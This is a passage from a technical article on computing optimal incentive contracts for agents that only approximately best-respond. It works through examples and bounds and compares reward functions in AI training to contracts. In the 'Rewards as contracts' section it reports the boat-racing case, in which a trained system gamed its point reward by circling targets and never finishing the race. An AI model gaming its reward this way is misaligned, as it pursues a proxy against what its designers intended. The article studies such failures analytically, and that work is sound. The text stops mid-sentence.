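# Computing optimal incentive contracts for agents that only approximately best-respond, as a model for reward design

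## What are an incentive contract and an approximate best response, and why compare them with training rewards?

An incentive contract is a schedule of payments that ties what one party earns to results another party can observe. For example, a brand might pay a social-media influencer per sale, or a website owner might pay a designer according to visitor numbers. Economists study these contracts in contract theory, the field for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. They call the party that sets the payments the principal and the party that responds to them the agent. The agent bears the burden of the work while the principal gets the benefit. The principal usually cannot see how hard the agent worked, so without a suitable contract the agent has little reason to try.

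Real agents often settle for an option close to their best, so a contract designed for the textbook agent, which always takes the best one, can turn out badly. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent take any nearly optimal action and proves that the principal can still compute the best contract efficiently. AI developers face a similar problem. They choose a reward, and training produces a system that scores well on it, though rarely as well as possible. The developers then bear the consequences of what the system does.

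### The hidden-action model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent has a finite list of actions. Action a costs the agent c_a and leads to one of several outcomes, with probabilities listed in F_a. Each outcome brings the principal some reward, and r lists those rewards. The principal sees the outcome but never the action, which economists call a hidden action, so payments can depend only on the outcome. A contract p lists the payment for each outcome, and the principal fixes it before the agent acts.

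Both parties care only about averages. If the agent takes action a under contract p, the expected utilities are

agent: F_a · p − c_a

principal: F_a · (r − p)

The dot means multiplying each outcome's probability by the number attached to that outcome and adding up the results. The payments cancel when we add the two utilities, leaving F_a · r − c_a, the welfare of the action. A contract splits this welfare between the two parties and also affects its size, because it changes which action the agent prefers.

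Two further assumptions matter later. The first, which economists call limited liability, is that payments run only from principal to agent, so no entry of p is negative. The second is that the agent always has an opt-out action, which costs the agent nothing and brings the principal nothing. Since payments are never negative, opting out leaves the agent with at least zero, so the principal needs no separate condition to ensure that the agent is willing to take part.

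### An example with three actions

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The principal pays the agent α for success and nothing for failure. The agent can idle, make a medium effort or make a high effort.

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of success | Welfare | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
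| Medium | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5α − 0.1 | 0.5(1 − α) |
| High | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9α − 0.3 | 0.9(1 − α) |

Dütting and colleagues note that with only two outcomes, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. We can therefore describe the contract here with one number without losing anything.

When α is below 0.2, the agent idles, because medium effort costs it more than it earns. Between 0.2 and 0.5, medium effort is best for the agent. At 0.5 high effort is equally good, and above 0.5 it is better. Raising α between these switching points costs the principal money without changing the agent's behaviour, so only the switching points need checking. At α = 0.2, with medium effort, the principal gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. At α = 0.5, with high effort, the principal gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is the principal's highest utility against an agent that best-responds exactly, and is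 usually called OPT.

At α = 0.5 the agent earns 0.15 from medium effort and 0.15 from high effort. It is exactly indifferent. This is no quirk of the numbers: if the agent strictly preferred high effort, the principal could shave the payment a little and get the same behaviour for less. Dütting and colleagues work through a richer case, with three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, and the same tie turns up. The best contract there pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, and the agent nets 0.5 from either of its two costly actions. (That contract earns the principal 3.5, against 3 for the best fixed share, so the one-number shortcut does not survive a third outcome.)

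In the same example, limited liability costs the principal 0.15. High effort generates welfare of 0.6, but the principal gets only 0.45 and the agent keeps the rest. If the agent could also pay the principal, the principal could sell it the whole project for 0.6. The agent would then keep the proceeds, so it would choose high effort and break even. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) treats this solution as trivial and unrealistic, since the principal usually has more money and is better placed to bear the risk.

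### Responses that are nearly best

At the optimal contract, α = 0.5, the agent does equally well with high or medium effort, but medium effort lowers the principal's utility from 0.45 to 0.25. The usual convention is that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. This is usually justified by noting that a slightly different contract would make the agent strictly prefer the intended action. Setting α = 0.51, for instance, makes high effort better than medium effort for the agent by 0.004 and lowers the principal's utility by 0.009. This works if the agent acts on a difference of 0.004, but many agents would not.

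Define the shortfall of an action as the amount by which its utility for the agent falls below the best utility available under the contract. Then fix a tolerance δ between 0 and 1. Bacchiocchi and colleagues scale all costs and rewards to lie between 0 and 1 as well, so in the example δ = 0.02 means two per cent of the value of a success. The δ-best responses to a contract p are the actions whose shortfall is strictly less than δ:

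A^δ(p) = { a : F_a · p − c_a > max over a′ of (F_a′ · p − c_a′) − δ }

Nothing in the model settles which of these actions the agent takes. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore score each contract by the δ-best response that is worst for the principal. A contract scored this way is a robust contract, and the best score the principal can reach is

OPT(δ) = max over p of ( min over a in A^δ(p) of F_a · (r − p) )

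In the example with δ = 0.02, both medium and high effort are δ-best responses at α = 0.5. Medium effort is worse for the principal, so the contract scores 0.25. To rule out medium effort, the principal must raise its shortfall to 0.02. The shortfall is 0.4α − 0.2, so α must be 0.55. High effort is then the only δ-best response, and the principal gets 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

The strict inequality in the definition is mostly a technicality, but without it this example would have no optimal contract. At α = 0.55, the shortfall of medium effort is exactly 0.02, so the strict definition excludes it. If the definition included actions with a shortfall of exactly δ, medium effort would count and the contract would score 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Raising α slightly above 0.55 would then exclude medium effort and give a score just under 0.405. The principal could get arbitrarily close to 0.405 but never reach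 it.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, found this problem in a wider class of games and chose the strict inequality to avoid it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds; contract design is one instance, with the principal as leader. In their example, the leader wants to play one move with certainty, but a harmful reply then has a shortfall of exactly δ, which the non-strict inequality allows. Mixing in a tiny probability of another move makes that reply worse for the follower and excludes it. The leader does better as this probability shrinks, but it cannot be zero, so no optimum exists. They proved that with the strict inequality, an optimum exists in every such game for every δ above zero.

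An optimal contract may also fail to exist when the follower best-responds exactly, if ties are broken against the leader. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic convention, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, in which it breaks them against the leader. In that paper's setting, an optimum always exists under the optimistic convention but may not exist under the pessimistic one. The same problem occurs in the three-action example. With ties broken against the leader, α = 0.5 yields 0.25 and α = 0.501 yields 0.4491, but no contract achieves 0.45.

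Scoring a contract by the worst case requires much less knowledge about the agent than the main alternative, which is to model the agent's mistakes statistically. In quantal response models, for example, the agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often. A principal that knows those probabilities can plan around them. Gan and colleagues point out that the worst-case approach makes no assumption about why the follower falls short. The leader may have misjudged the follower's utilities, the follower may have misperceived the leader's strategy, or the follower may be unable to find its best response. Only the size of the shortfall matters. The drawback is that the principal pays to guard against the worst tolerated response even if the agent would seldom have taken it.

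### Tolerance that helps the principal

An agent's tolerance for small losses can also help the principal, and an older line of research assumes that it does. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) call an action δ-incentive-compatible (δ-IC) if the agent loses at most δ by taking it instead of its best action. They assume that the agent takes whichever δ-IC action is best for the principal, as if the principal had recommended it.

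In support of this reading, they cite evidence that workers "gift" effort to their employers, and an argument that people are reluctant to depart from a proposed action when finding a better one is laborious or uncomfortable. Under this reading, the principal benefits from the agent's tolerance. In the example, with δ = 0.02, the principal can cut α to 0.45. High effort then earns the agent 0.105 and medium effort 0.125, so high effort is just within tolerance, and the principal gets 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

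| Assumption about the agent (δ = 0.02) | Best α | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: takes the tolerated action that is best for the principal | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| Exact best response, ties in the principal's favour | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pessimistic: takes the δ-best response that is worst for the principal | 0.55 | 0.405 |

The same two per cent raises the principal's utility by 0.045 if the agent errs in the principal's favour and lowers it by 0.045 if the agent errs the other way. A principal that offers 0.45, expecting the agent to err in its favour, gets only medium effort and a utility of 0.275 if the agent simply maximises. A principal that offers 0.55 to an agent that would have erred in its favour still gets high effort and only overpays. This asymmetry is a decent argument for the pessimistic reading when little is known about the agent, and a weaker one when more is known.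 From here on, "robust" refers to the pessimistic reading.

### What "computable" means here

In logic, a problem is computable if some procedure is certain to solve it, however long that takes. By that standard, there would be little to prove about robust contracts. Gan and colleagues give a procedure for their games that works through the possible sets of δ-best responses and always finishes. With n actions there are about 2^n such sets, which is more than a billion billion for 60 actions.

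Computer scientists therefore ask for polynomial time, meaning a running time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The input lists the costs, rewards and probabilities, so its size depends on the number of actions, the number of outcomes and the number of digits in each entry. For agents that best-respond exactly, economists have had a method of this kind since the work of Grossman and Hart in 1983. The method finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer each action, then picks the action that leaves the principal with the most. Each search is a linear program (maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which standard software can solve in polynomial time. In the example, the cheapest way to get medium effort is α = 0.2, which leaves the principal with 0.4, and the cheapest way to get high effort is α = 0.5, which leaves 0.45, so the method picks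 high effort.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved that something similar works for robust contracts, giving a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best one exactly. This was far from obvious, because Gan and colleagues had shown that even closely approximating the best robust strategy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games, meaning that nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most researchers expect that none exists.

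### Rewards as contracts

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of a situation (a "state") and an action. The system's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy gives every possible response a probability. The scores often come from a reward model, a second system that has learned from people's stated preferences to rate responses. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters in many small steps, each meant to raise the average reward. It ends when the budget runs out or the reward stops improving, and there is generally no guarantee that the final policy is the best possible.

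*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the idea of treating a reward function as a contract. It starts from a well-known failure in which OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system scored highly by circling around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Like a flawed contract, the reward encouraged something other than what the designers wanted. Economists have long accepted that no contract covers every contingency, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some things. The paper identifies similar problems in AI, such as unforeseen side effects, the effort of engineering a better reward, and goals that no known technique can turn into a trainable reward. It concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable,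 and largely unavoidable", and that designers should study the best imperfect reward as economists study the best incomplete contract.

They also raised the obvious objection that a human worker arrives with their own interests, which is why an employer has to offer incentives, whereas an AI system has no prior interests because its objective comes from the designer. They answered that a conflict can still arise once training has begun on a particular reward function, since the reward as written may differ from what people actually value. This answer is reasonable, but it does not make the two cases the same. Other differences, such as who bears the cost of a high reward, need a closer look before anyone relies on the comparison.

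Their concern was the wrong reward. The boat was, if anything, too good at collecting points. Approximate best responses introduce a separate failure, in which the reward may be sensible but the system does not maximise it. In this comparison, the reward function corresponds to the contract, the trained system to the agent, and the optimisation that training leaves undone to the agent's shortfall. The worst-case definition is attractive here because it does not depend on the cause of the shortfall. Bacchiocchi and colleagues already include "the agent is not powerful enough to compute its best response" in their list of causes.

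In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues suggest that programmed agents may show a "hyper-rationality" that one could hardly attribute to people. That seems right for agents programmed to solve a small optimisation problem, but language models, as currently trained, tend to fall short of a best response, partly by design. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they began with, in order to keep its language fluent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a model that starts out giving a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. A pure reward-maximiser would always answer neutrally, giving the user a value of 2. With a penalty of moderate strength, the trained model answers neutrally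 only 23 per cent of the time, giving the user an average value of 1.23.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to widen the gap between the rewards for good and bad behaviour beyond what an exact maximiser would need, much as the principal in the example moves from α = 0.5 to α = 0.55. If the designer sets the rewards at 0 and 3 instead of the user's true values of 1 and 2, the probability of the neutral answer rises to 69 per cent and the user's average utility to 1.69. Both approaches have a limit. A principal that pays too much has nothing left, and Wang and colleagues cap the rewards because extreme ones encourage the model to score highly with poor or incoherent answers. The designer in their model has one large advantage over a principal who writes a robust contract, because a known formula gives the trained model's behaviour for any reward, whereas the principal knows only that the agent's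 shortfall is less than δ.

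## How much does near-optimal behaviour by the agent cost the principal?

In the three-action example, the tie at α = 0.5 means that any tolerance, even a δ of one in a million, cuts the contract's score from 0.45 to 0.25, a drop of 44 per cent. A principal that keeps this contract can therefore lose this much even when the agent's errors are tiny.

That loss applies to one contract, though, and a principal that knows δ can recover most of it by choosing a different one, such as α = 0.55 at δ = 0.02. The gap between OPT and OPT(δ), which Bacchiocchi and colleagues call the price of robustness, is therefore a more useful measure. In the example it is 0.045 at δ = 0.02.

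### The whole curve for the example

The principal can insist on high effort, or accept medium effort and only ensure that the agent does not idle. Paying for failure helps in neither case, because it costs the principal more and weakens the agent's incentive to succeed.

To ensure high effort, the principal must make medium effort worth at least δ less to the agent than high effort. The difference is 0.4α − 0.2, so the lowest payment that works is α = 0.5 + 2.5δ. The principal then gets 0.9(1 − α) = 0.45 − 2.25δ. This payment also rules out idling, which is worth 0.15 + 2.25δ less to the agent than high effort, and that is more than δ.

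If the principal aims only for medium effort, the contract just has to make idling worse for the agent by δ. When medium effort is the agent's best action, idling gives the agent 0.5α − 0.1 less. The lowest sufficient payment is therefore α = 0.2 + 2δ, and the principal gets 0.5(1 − α) = 0.4 − δ. The agent might choose high effort instead, if that is also within tolerance, but this would only benefit the principal, so it does not affect the worst case.

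So requiring high effort is better at δ = 0, 0.45 against 0.4, but its value falls more than twice as fast as δ grows. Both options give 0.36 at δ = 0.04, and above that the principal stops requiring high effort.

The slopes differ because high and medium effort produce fairly similar results. Suppose the principal wants to separate an action that succeeds with probability q from a lower-effort action that succeeds with probability q′. Raising α by one unit widens the difference in the agent's utility by q − q′ but costs the principal q, because the principal pays the increase on every success, not just the extra ones. An extra δ of separation therefore costs δ × q/(q − q′). The multiplier is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for high against medium effort and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for medium effort against idling.

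At δ = 0.04, the payment for success drops abruptly from 0.6 to 0.28. The principal is indifferent between the two contracts, but the agent's utility falls from 0.24 to 0.04. Up to this point, robustness only transfers utility from the principal to the agent, who still makes high effort. Beyond it, welfare drops from 0.6 to 0.4 because the principal no longer pays for high effort.

The curve bends once more at δ = 0.15, where the payment 0.2 + 2δ reaches 0.5 and high effort becomes the agent's best action again. From then on, idling falls short of the best action by 0.9α − 0.3, which grows faster with α than before, so the principal can exclude idling with α = (0.3 + δ)/0.9. Medium effort remains within tolerance and is still the worst case, so the principal gets 0.5(1 − α) = (0.6 − δ)/1.8. The principal doesn't count on getting high effort, which is useful only because it raises the utility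 against which idling is compared. At δ = 0.6 the payment reaches 1 and the principal has nothing left.

| Tolerance δ | Best payment α | Worst δ-best response | OPT(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.5 + 2.5δ | High | 0.45 − 2.25δ |
| 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.2 + 2δ | Medium | 0.4 − δ |
| 0.15 to 0.6 | (0.3 + δ)/0.9 | Medium | (0.6 − δ)/1.8 |
| 0.6 and above | 0 | Idle | 0 |

### A guarantee for every contract problem

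The slopes in this table depend on the costs and probabilities in the example. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every problem of this kind, with any number of actions and outcomes, as long as costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1:

OPT(δ) ≥ OPT − 2√δ + δ

The proof takes the best contract for an exact maximiser, p, and changes it so that the agent gets a share of whatever the principal would have kept. The new contract is

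p′ = (1 − √δ)p + √δ·r

where r is the list of the principal's rewards. For each outcome, the principal used to keep r − p. Under p′ it keeps (1 − √δ)(r − p), and the remaining fraction √δ goes to the agent. No payment in p′ is negative, because none in p or r is.

For any action x, let V(x) and U(x) be the agent's and the principal's utilities under the old contract p. Under the new contract, the agent gets V(x) + √δ·U(x) and the principal gets (1 − √δ)·U(x). This gives the agent a small added incentive to choose actions with higher U(x), which the rest of the proof depends on.

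Let a be the agent's exact best response to p, so that U(a) = OPT. Let b be whichever δ-best response to p′ is worst for the principal. Since b falls short by less than δ under p′,

V(b) + √δ·U(b) > V(a) + √δ·U(a) − δ

The agent preferred a under the old contract, or was at worst indifferent, so V(a) is at least V(b). Dropping these two terms therefore keeps the inequality true, and leaves √δ·(U(a) − U(b)) < δ. Dividing by √δ gives

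U(a) − U(b) < √δ

In words, the agent may still pick the wrong action, but not one that would have cost the principal √δ or more under the old contract. A worse action would also have cost the agent too much through its new share. The principal's utility from b under the new contract is then

(1 − √δ)·U(b) > (1 − √δ)(OPT − √δ) = OPT − √δ(1 + OPT) + δ

Rewards are at most 1 and payments are not negative, so OPT is at most 1. Replacing OPT with 1 inside the bracket gives the stated bound, and the best robust contract does at least as well as p′.

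The share √δ balances two losses. If the principal shares a fraction τ instead, the same argument shows that it loses at most δ/τ from the agent's choice and at most τ from the sharing. Increasing τ lowers the first bound and raises the second. Their sum, τ + δ/τ, is smallest at τ = √δ, where the two bounds are equal.

In the example with δ = 0.02, the general guarantee is only 0.187, while the sharing contract gives the principal 0.386. Two steps in the proof account for the gap. One replaces OPT by 1, and keeping its actual value of 0.45 would raise the guarantee to 0.265. The other allows for an action b that the agent would only just tolerate and that is nearly √δ worse for the principal, but the example has no such action. The sharing contract pays the agent a share α = 0.5 × 0.859 + 0.141, or about 0.571. Medium effort is then 0.028 worse for the agent than high effort, which is more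 than the 0.02 the agent tolerates, so the agent chooses high effort.

| At δ = 0.02 | Payment α | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best contract for an exact maximiser, unchanged | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| General guarantee | n/a | at least 0.187 |
| Sharing a fraction √δ | 0.571 | 0.386 |
| Best robust contract | 0.55 | 0.405 |

The sharing recipe thus recovers 0.136, compared with 0.155 for the best robust contract, which is pretty good for a formula that uses nothing about the agent except δ. But it's less reliable than this one comparison suggests. At δ = 0.04 it gives α = 0.6 and is exactly optimal. Just above 0.04, medium effort comes within tolerance and the recipe's score falls to about 0.2, while the best robust contract still scores nearly 0.36. This is consistent with the recipe's guarantee, which is only 0.09 at that point and is negative above δ ≈ 0.067. A principal that knows the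 agent's costs and probabilities has little reason to use the recipe, because a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best robust contract exactly. The recipe is more useful to a principal that already has a working contract and knows little about the agent's alternatives.

### An upper bound from opting out

Robustness also has an unavoidable cost. Let SW (for "social welfare") be the highest welfare of any action. Then

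OPT(δ) ≤ max{0, SW − δ}

The proof uses the agent's opt-out action. If OPT(δ) is zero, there is nothing to show. If it is positive, opting out cannot be a δ-best response to the best robust contract, because the principal earns at most zero when the agent opts out. Opting out must therefore give the agent at least δ less than its best action does. Since opting out gives the agent at least zero, its best action must give it at least δ. That action is itself a δ-best response, so the principal's score is no higher than its utility from that action, which is the action's welfare minus the agent's utility, and so at most SW − δ.

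The principal therefore has to offer a gain of at least δ to an agent that might ignore anything smaller. In the example, when δ is between 0.04 and 0.15, the payment leaves the agent with δ from medium effort, and the principal gets the rest of that action's welfare, 0.4 − δ.

A simple example shows that this upper bound is tight. The agent has two costless actions, one that always fails and one that always succeeds, and success is worth 1 to the principal. If the agent maximises exactly and breaks ties in the principal's favour, the principal can pay nothing and get 1. If the agent has tolerance δ, the principal has to pay δ for a success and gets 1 − δ. SW is 1 here, so the bound holds with equality.

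For the three-action example at δ = 0.02, the upper bound is 0.58, which is uninformative because OPT is only 0.45. The bound becomes more useful as δ grows. Because welfare cannot exceed 1, the bound implies that OPT(δ) approaches zero in every problem as δ approaches 1.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that OPT(δ) never increases with δ and has no jumps. It can't increase because a larger tolerance only adds to the actions the agent might take, which can lower a contract's score but never raise it. To rule out jumps, they apply the sharing step to the best contract for tolerance δ, giving the agent a further fraction √ε of what the principal keeps. At tolerance δ + ε, the resulting contract scores no more than 2√ε − ε below OPT(δ). This loss goes to zero as ε does, so OPT(δ + ε) must be close to OPT(δ) when ε is small. The same argument shows that OPT(δ) approaches OPT as δ goes to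 zero.

This makes the fall from 0.45 to 0.25 less worrying. A fixed contract's score can drop sharply at an arbitrarily small δ, but the best achievable score cannot if the principal adjusts the contract. In general Stackelberg games, even the best achievable score can change abruptly.

### Proportional losses and square-root losses

The lower bound contains the square root of the agent's tolerance δ, so the loss it allows is large relative to δ when δ is small. A δ of 0.0001 allows a loss of about 0.02, two hundred times the tolerance. To halve the loss the bound allows, the principal needs an agent with roughly a quarter of the tolerance. In the example, however, the principal loses only 2.25δ when δ is small.

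The proof explains the difference. Under the old contract p, some actions would give the principal less than OPT. Let g be the smallest such shortfall. If the principal shares a fraction δ/g of what it keeps, each of those actions reduces the agent's share by at least g × δ/g = δ, so none of them is a δ-best response. The principal loses at most OPT × δ/g. In the example, the action with the smallest shortfall is medium effort, with g = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, so OPT/g = 0.45/0.2 = 2.25, the slope found above. At δ = 0.02 the required share is 0.1 instead of 0.141, which gives the optimal payment of 0.55.

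With finitely many actions, g is always positive, so the loss is at most proportional to δ when δ is small enough. But g can be tiny if the agent has many actions that differ only slightly, and then the proportional bound is useful only when δ is very small. Bacchiocchi and colleagues use such a case to show that their lower bound is tight. All of the agent's actions have zero cost and differ only in their chance of success, and a success is worth 1 to the principal. If the agent maximises exactly and breaks ties in the principal's favour, the principal pays nothing and OPT is 1.

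To see what happens with tolerance, suppose for simplicity that the agent can choose any chance of success q between 0 and 1. If the principal pays α for a success, an action with chance q falls short by α(1 − q). The agent may therefore let q drop to just above 1 − δ/α, and the principal gets about

(1 − α)(1 − δ/α) = 1 − α − δ/α + δ

The best α is √δ, for the same balancing reason as before, and it leaves the principal with 1 − 2√δ + δ, which equals the lower bound. At δ = 0.02 this is 0.737. The principal pays out about 14 per cent of the value of each success and loses about 14 per cent of the successes, so an agent with a two per cent tolerance reduces the principal's utility by 26 per cent. Bacchiocchi and colleagues reach this bound to within an amount proportional to 1/n, using 2n + 1 actions, most of which have a success chance close to 1 − √δ.

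The published bound is tight only when OPT equals 1, as it does in all the paper's hard cases. When OPT is lower, the square-root dependence on δ remains, but the unsimplified expression in the proof, (1 − √δ)(OPT − √δ), is strictly better than the published bound, so no problem with a lower OPT comes arbitrarily close to the published figure at a fixed δ.

Which of the two patterns matters in practice depends on the agent's options. If its next-best alternative is a visibly different way of working, the principal can exclude it with only a modest loss. If the agent can reduce its effort in small steps, some action will always fall just inside the tolerance, and the principal should expect a loss closer to the square-root pattern.

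### Where the sharing idea comes from

Bacchiocchi and colleagues credit the move from p towards r to *The Complexity of Contracts*, in which Dütting and colleagues used it for a different purpose. Their agent errs in the principal's favour. They addressed how much of the principal's utility depends on these favourable errors by converting any contract for such an agent into one that works for an exact maximiser, using the same formula, (1 − √δ)p + √δ·r. They explain that the transfer makes the agent's incentives "more aligned" with the principal's.

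In the example at δ = 0.02, the conversion raises the obliging agent's payment from 0.45 to about 0.528. High effort is then the agent's best action, and the principal gets 0.425 instead of 0.495. In general, if the obliging agent earns the principal Π, the principal is guaranteed (1 − √δ)(Π − √δ) after conversion, which is the expression in the robust proof with Π in place of OPT. The algebra is also nearly identical, and the only real difference is that the tolerance applies to the agent's choice under the old contract, whereas in the robust proof it applies to the choice under the new one.

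Dütting and colleagues also showed that the conversion cannot always preserve a fixed fraction of the principal's utility without subtracting a further amount. For any δ up to one half, they construct a problem in which the obliging agent earns the principal a third more than OPT. When the rewards in that problem are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, OPT is smaller than δ, so the extra third is less than δ/3. But for a principal with little to gain, even a small difference can be a large fraction of its utility.

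The idea is older than this paper. In *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, Carroll and Meng (2016) studied a principal that is slightly unsure how the agent's actions translate into output ("moral hazard" is the economists' name for the hidden-action problem). They protected the contract by refunding a small fraction of the profit to the agent. They also showed that, as the uncertainty shrinks, this is essentially the best worst-case result for any modification that ignores the details of the environment. A principal that knows g, which is one of those details, can share 10 per cent instead of 14 in the three-action example.

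Madarász and Prat (2010), in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, study a related pricing problem, in which a seller offers a menu of products and prices to a buyer whose tastes it knows only roughly. The seller has a short list of typical buyers. Each real buyer resembles one of them, and their valuations of any product differ by at most e. (Madarász and Prat write e as Kε, where ε measures the distance between real and typical buyers and K how fast valuations change with that distance.) The seller computes the best menu for the typical buyers, then lowers each product's price by a fixed fraction τ of the profit it would have made on that product.

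A real buyer may not choose the product intended for the typical buyer it resembles. But the two buyers' valuations of each product differ by at most e, so the real buyer's choice is within 2e of the best choice for the typical one. A seller that has slightly misjudged an exact maximiser therefore faces much the same problem as a principal whose agent has a tolerance of δ = 2e. The discount makes profitable products more attractive and limits the loss from an unintended choice to 2e/τ. The discount itself costs at most τ when the largest possible profit is 1. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when τ = √(2e), where it equals 2√(2e) and matches the 2√δ of the contract bound.

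The bound of 2√(2e) limits how far the seller's actual profit can fall below the profit its simplified model predicted. The bound doubles to 4√(2e) when the comparison is with what the seller could have earned with full knowledge of its buyers, because the seller may also have chosen the wrong products. A principal avoids this second loss if it computes a robust contract from known costs and probabilities. If it has only estimated them, it avoids the loss only when its estimates happen to identify the right contract to start from.

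Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, also prove a converse that has no counterpart in the contract results. If a seller starts with the best menu for its model and adjusts the prices by a rule that does not share profit, its loss need not vanish as the model approaches the truth. The same is true if it leaves the menu unchanged. As with the contract α = 0.5, this happens because profit maximisation pushes prices to the point where some buyers are exactly indifferent, and a slight error in the model may then lead those buyers to choose a much less profitable product.

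All of these remedies give the agent or buyer a stake in the other side's profit, but usually a small one. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, reached a more extreme conclusion for a principal that knows some of the agent's possible actions but believes there may be others. If the principal judges each contract by its worst case over the unknown actions, then under very general conditions the best contract is linear, paying the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. A robust contract for an agent with a small tolerance δ need not be linear, because as δ goes to zero the problem becomes the ordinary one, where a fixed share is often not the best contract.

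In the earlier case, where the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, the best contract for an exact maximiser pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. With a tolerance of two per cent of the top reward, the sharing recipe pays about 3.57 for the top outcome and 0.14 for the middle one. The recipe therefore pays about 25 times as much for the top outcome as for the middle one, compared with seven times under a contract that pays a fixed share of the reward.

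## How can the best robust contract be computed in polynomial time?

The algorithm for the best robust contract builds on the method for an agent that best-responds exactly. Both need every action's cost and outcome probabilities.

### One linear program per action

Write u^A(p, a) = F_a · p − c_a for the agent's utility from action a under contract p, and u^P(p, a) = F_a · (r − p) for the principal's. For an exact maximiser, the Grossman–Hart method solves this linear program for each action a:

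minimise F_a · p

subject to u^A(p, a) ≥ u^A(p, a′) for every other action a′, and p ≥ 0

The unknowns are the payments, one for each outcome, and n actions take n programs.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting et al., 2018) notes that each program either finds the cheapest payments that get the agent to take a given action or shows that no contract can. It also gives a condition that Hermalin and Katz found in 1991. No contract works exactly when the agent could reproduce the action's outcome probabilities by randomising among its other actions at a lower average cost. The random mixture would then earn the agent the same expected payment at a lower cost, so no payments for outcomes could make the agent prefer the action.

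The method also works outside contract theory. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study games in which a leader commits to a random mix of its own actions and promises the follower payments that depend on the outcome. If the follower best-responds exactly, solving one linear program per follower action is again enough to find the optimal commitment.

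### Why tolerance breaks this method

The obvious adaptation, requiring the intended action to beat every other action by at least δ, does not always find the best robust contract. It still takes only n programs, and any contract it finds is safe because the intended action is then the only δ-best response.

The three-action example shows this at δ = 0.1. High effort becomes the only δ-best response at α = 0.75. No α makes medium effort the only δ-best response, because ruling out idling requires α to be at least 0.4 and ruling out high effort requires it to be at most 0.25. The Hermalin–Katz condition has a counterpart here. An agent that makes a high effort five times out of nine and otherwise idles succeeds half the time, just as with medium effort, at an average cost of 0.167. This is 0.067 more than medium effort costs, so medium effort cannot beat both alternatives by more than 0.067,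 which is less than δ. The adapted method therefore chooses α = 0.75, which leaves the principal with only 0.225.

Yet α = 0.4 guarantees the principal 0.3, even though high effort is still within tolerance. The adapted method goes wrong because it requires ruling out a harmless action.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore ask for less. Suppose the principal guesses two actions, the agent's best response a* and the δ-best response that is worst for the principal, a^δ. Every action a then has to meet at least one of two conditions:

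exclusion: u^A(p, a) ≤ u^A(p, a*) − δ

harmlessness: u^P(p, a) ≥ u^P(p, a^δ)

The principal chooses the contract p to maximise u^P(p, a^δ), subject to the constraint that each action a is either excluded or harmless. An action a is excluded if it gives the agent at least δ less utility than a best response, so it is not a δ-best response. It is harmless if the principal does at least as well from a as from a^δ.

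A linear program cannot impose a choice between two constraints. The contracts that satisfy a set of linear constraints always form a convex set, meaning that if two contracts qualify, so does every contract between them. The contracts that satisfy the either-or constraint may not form a convex set. Suppose δ = 0.02 and we guess (mistakenly) that idling is the agent's best response and high effort the worst tolerated one. Medium effort meets the exclusion condition when α is at most 0.16. It meets the harmlessness condition when α is at least 1, because the principal then gains nothing from a success and does not lose from having fewer of them. Between these two ranges, for example at α = 0.5, it meets neither condition.

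One way around this is to choose which condition each action should meet, and to solve a linear program for every combination of choices. That takes 2^n programs per guess, the same exponential growth as in Gan and colleagues' procedure for general Stackelberg games. Their procedure also fixes the whole set of δ-best responses in advance, so it has to require some actions to have a shortfall strictly below δ. Linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, so Gan and colleagues relax them and then prove that the relaxation does not affect the result. The either-or constraint avoids this problem because it never requires an action to be within tolerance.

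### Two limits on the same payment

The way out of the 2^n combinations is to write both conditions in terms of the expected payment for action a, F_a · p. Substituting the definitions of the utilities and rearranging gives

exclusion: F_a · p ≤ c_a + u^A(p, a*) − δ

harmlessness: F_a · p ≤ F_a · r − u^P(p, a^δ)

Both conditions are now upper limits on one number. Meeting at least one of them is the same as meeting whichever limit is higher. The exclusion limit is the higher one, or they are equal, when

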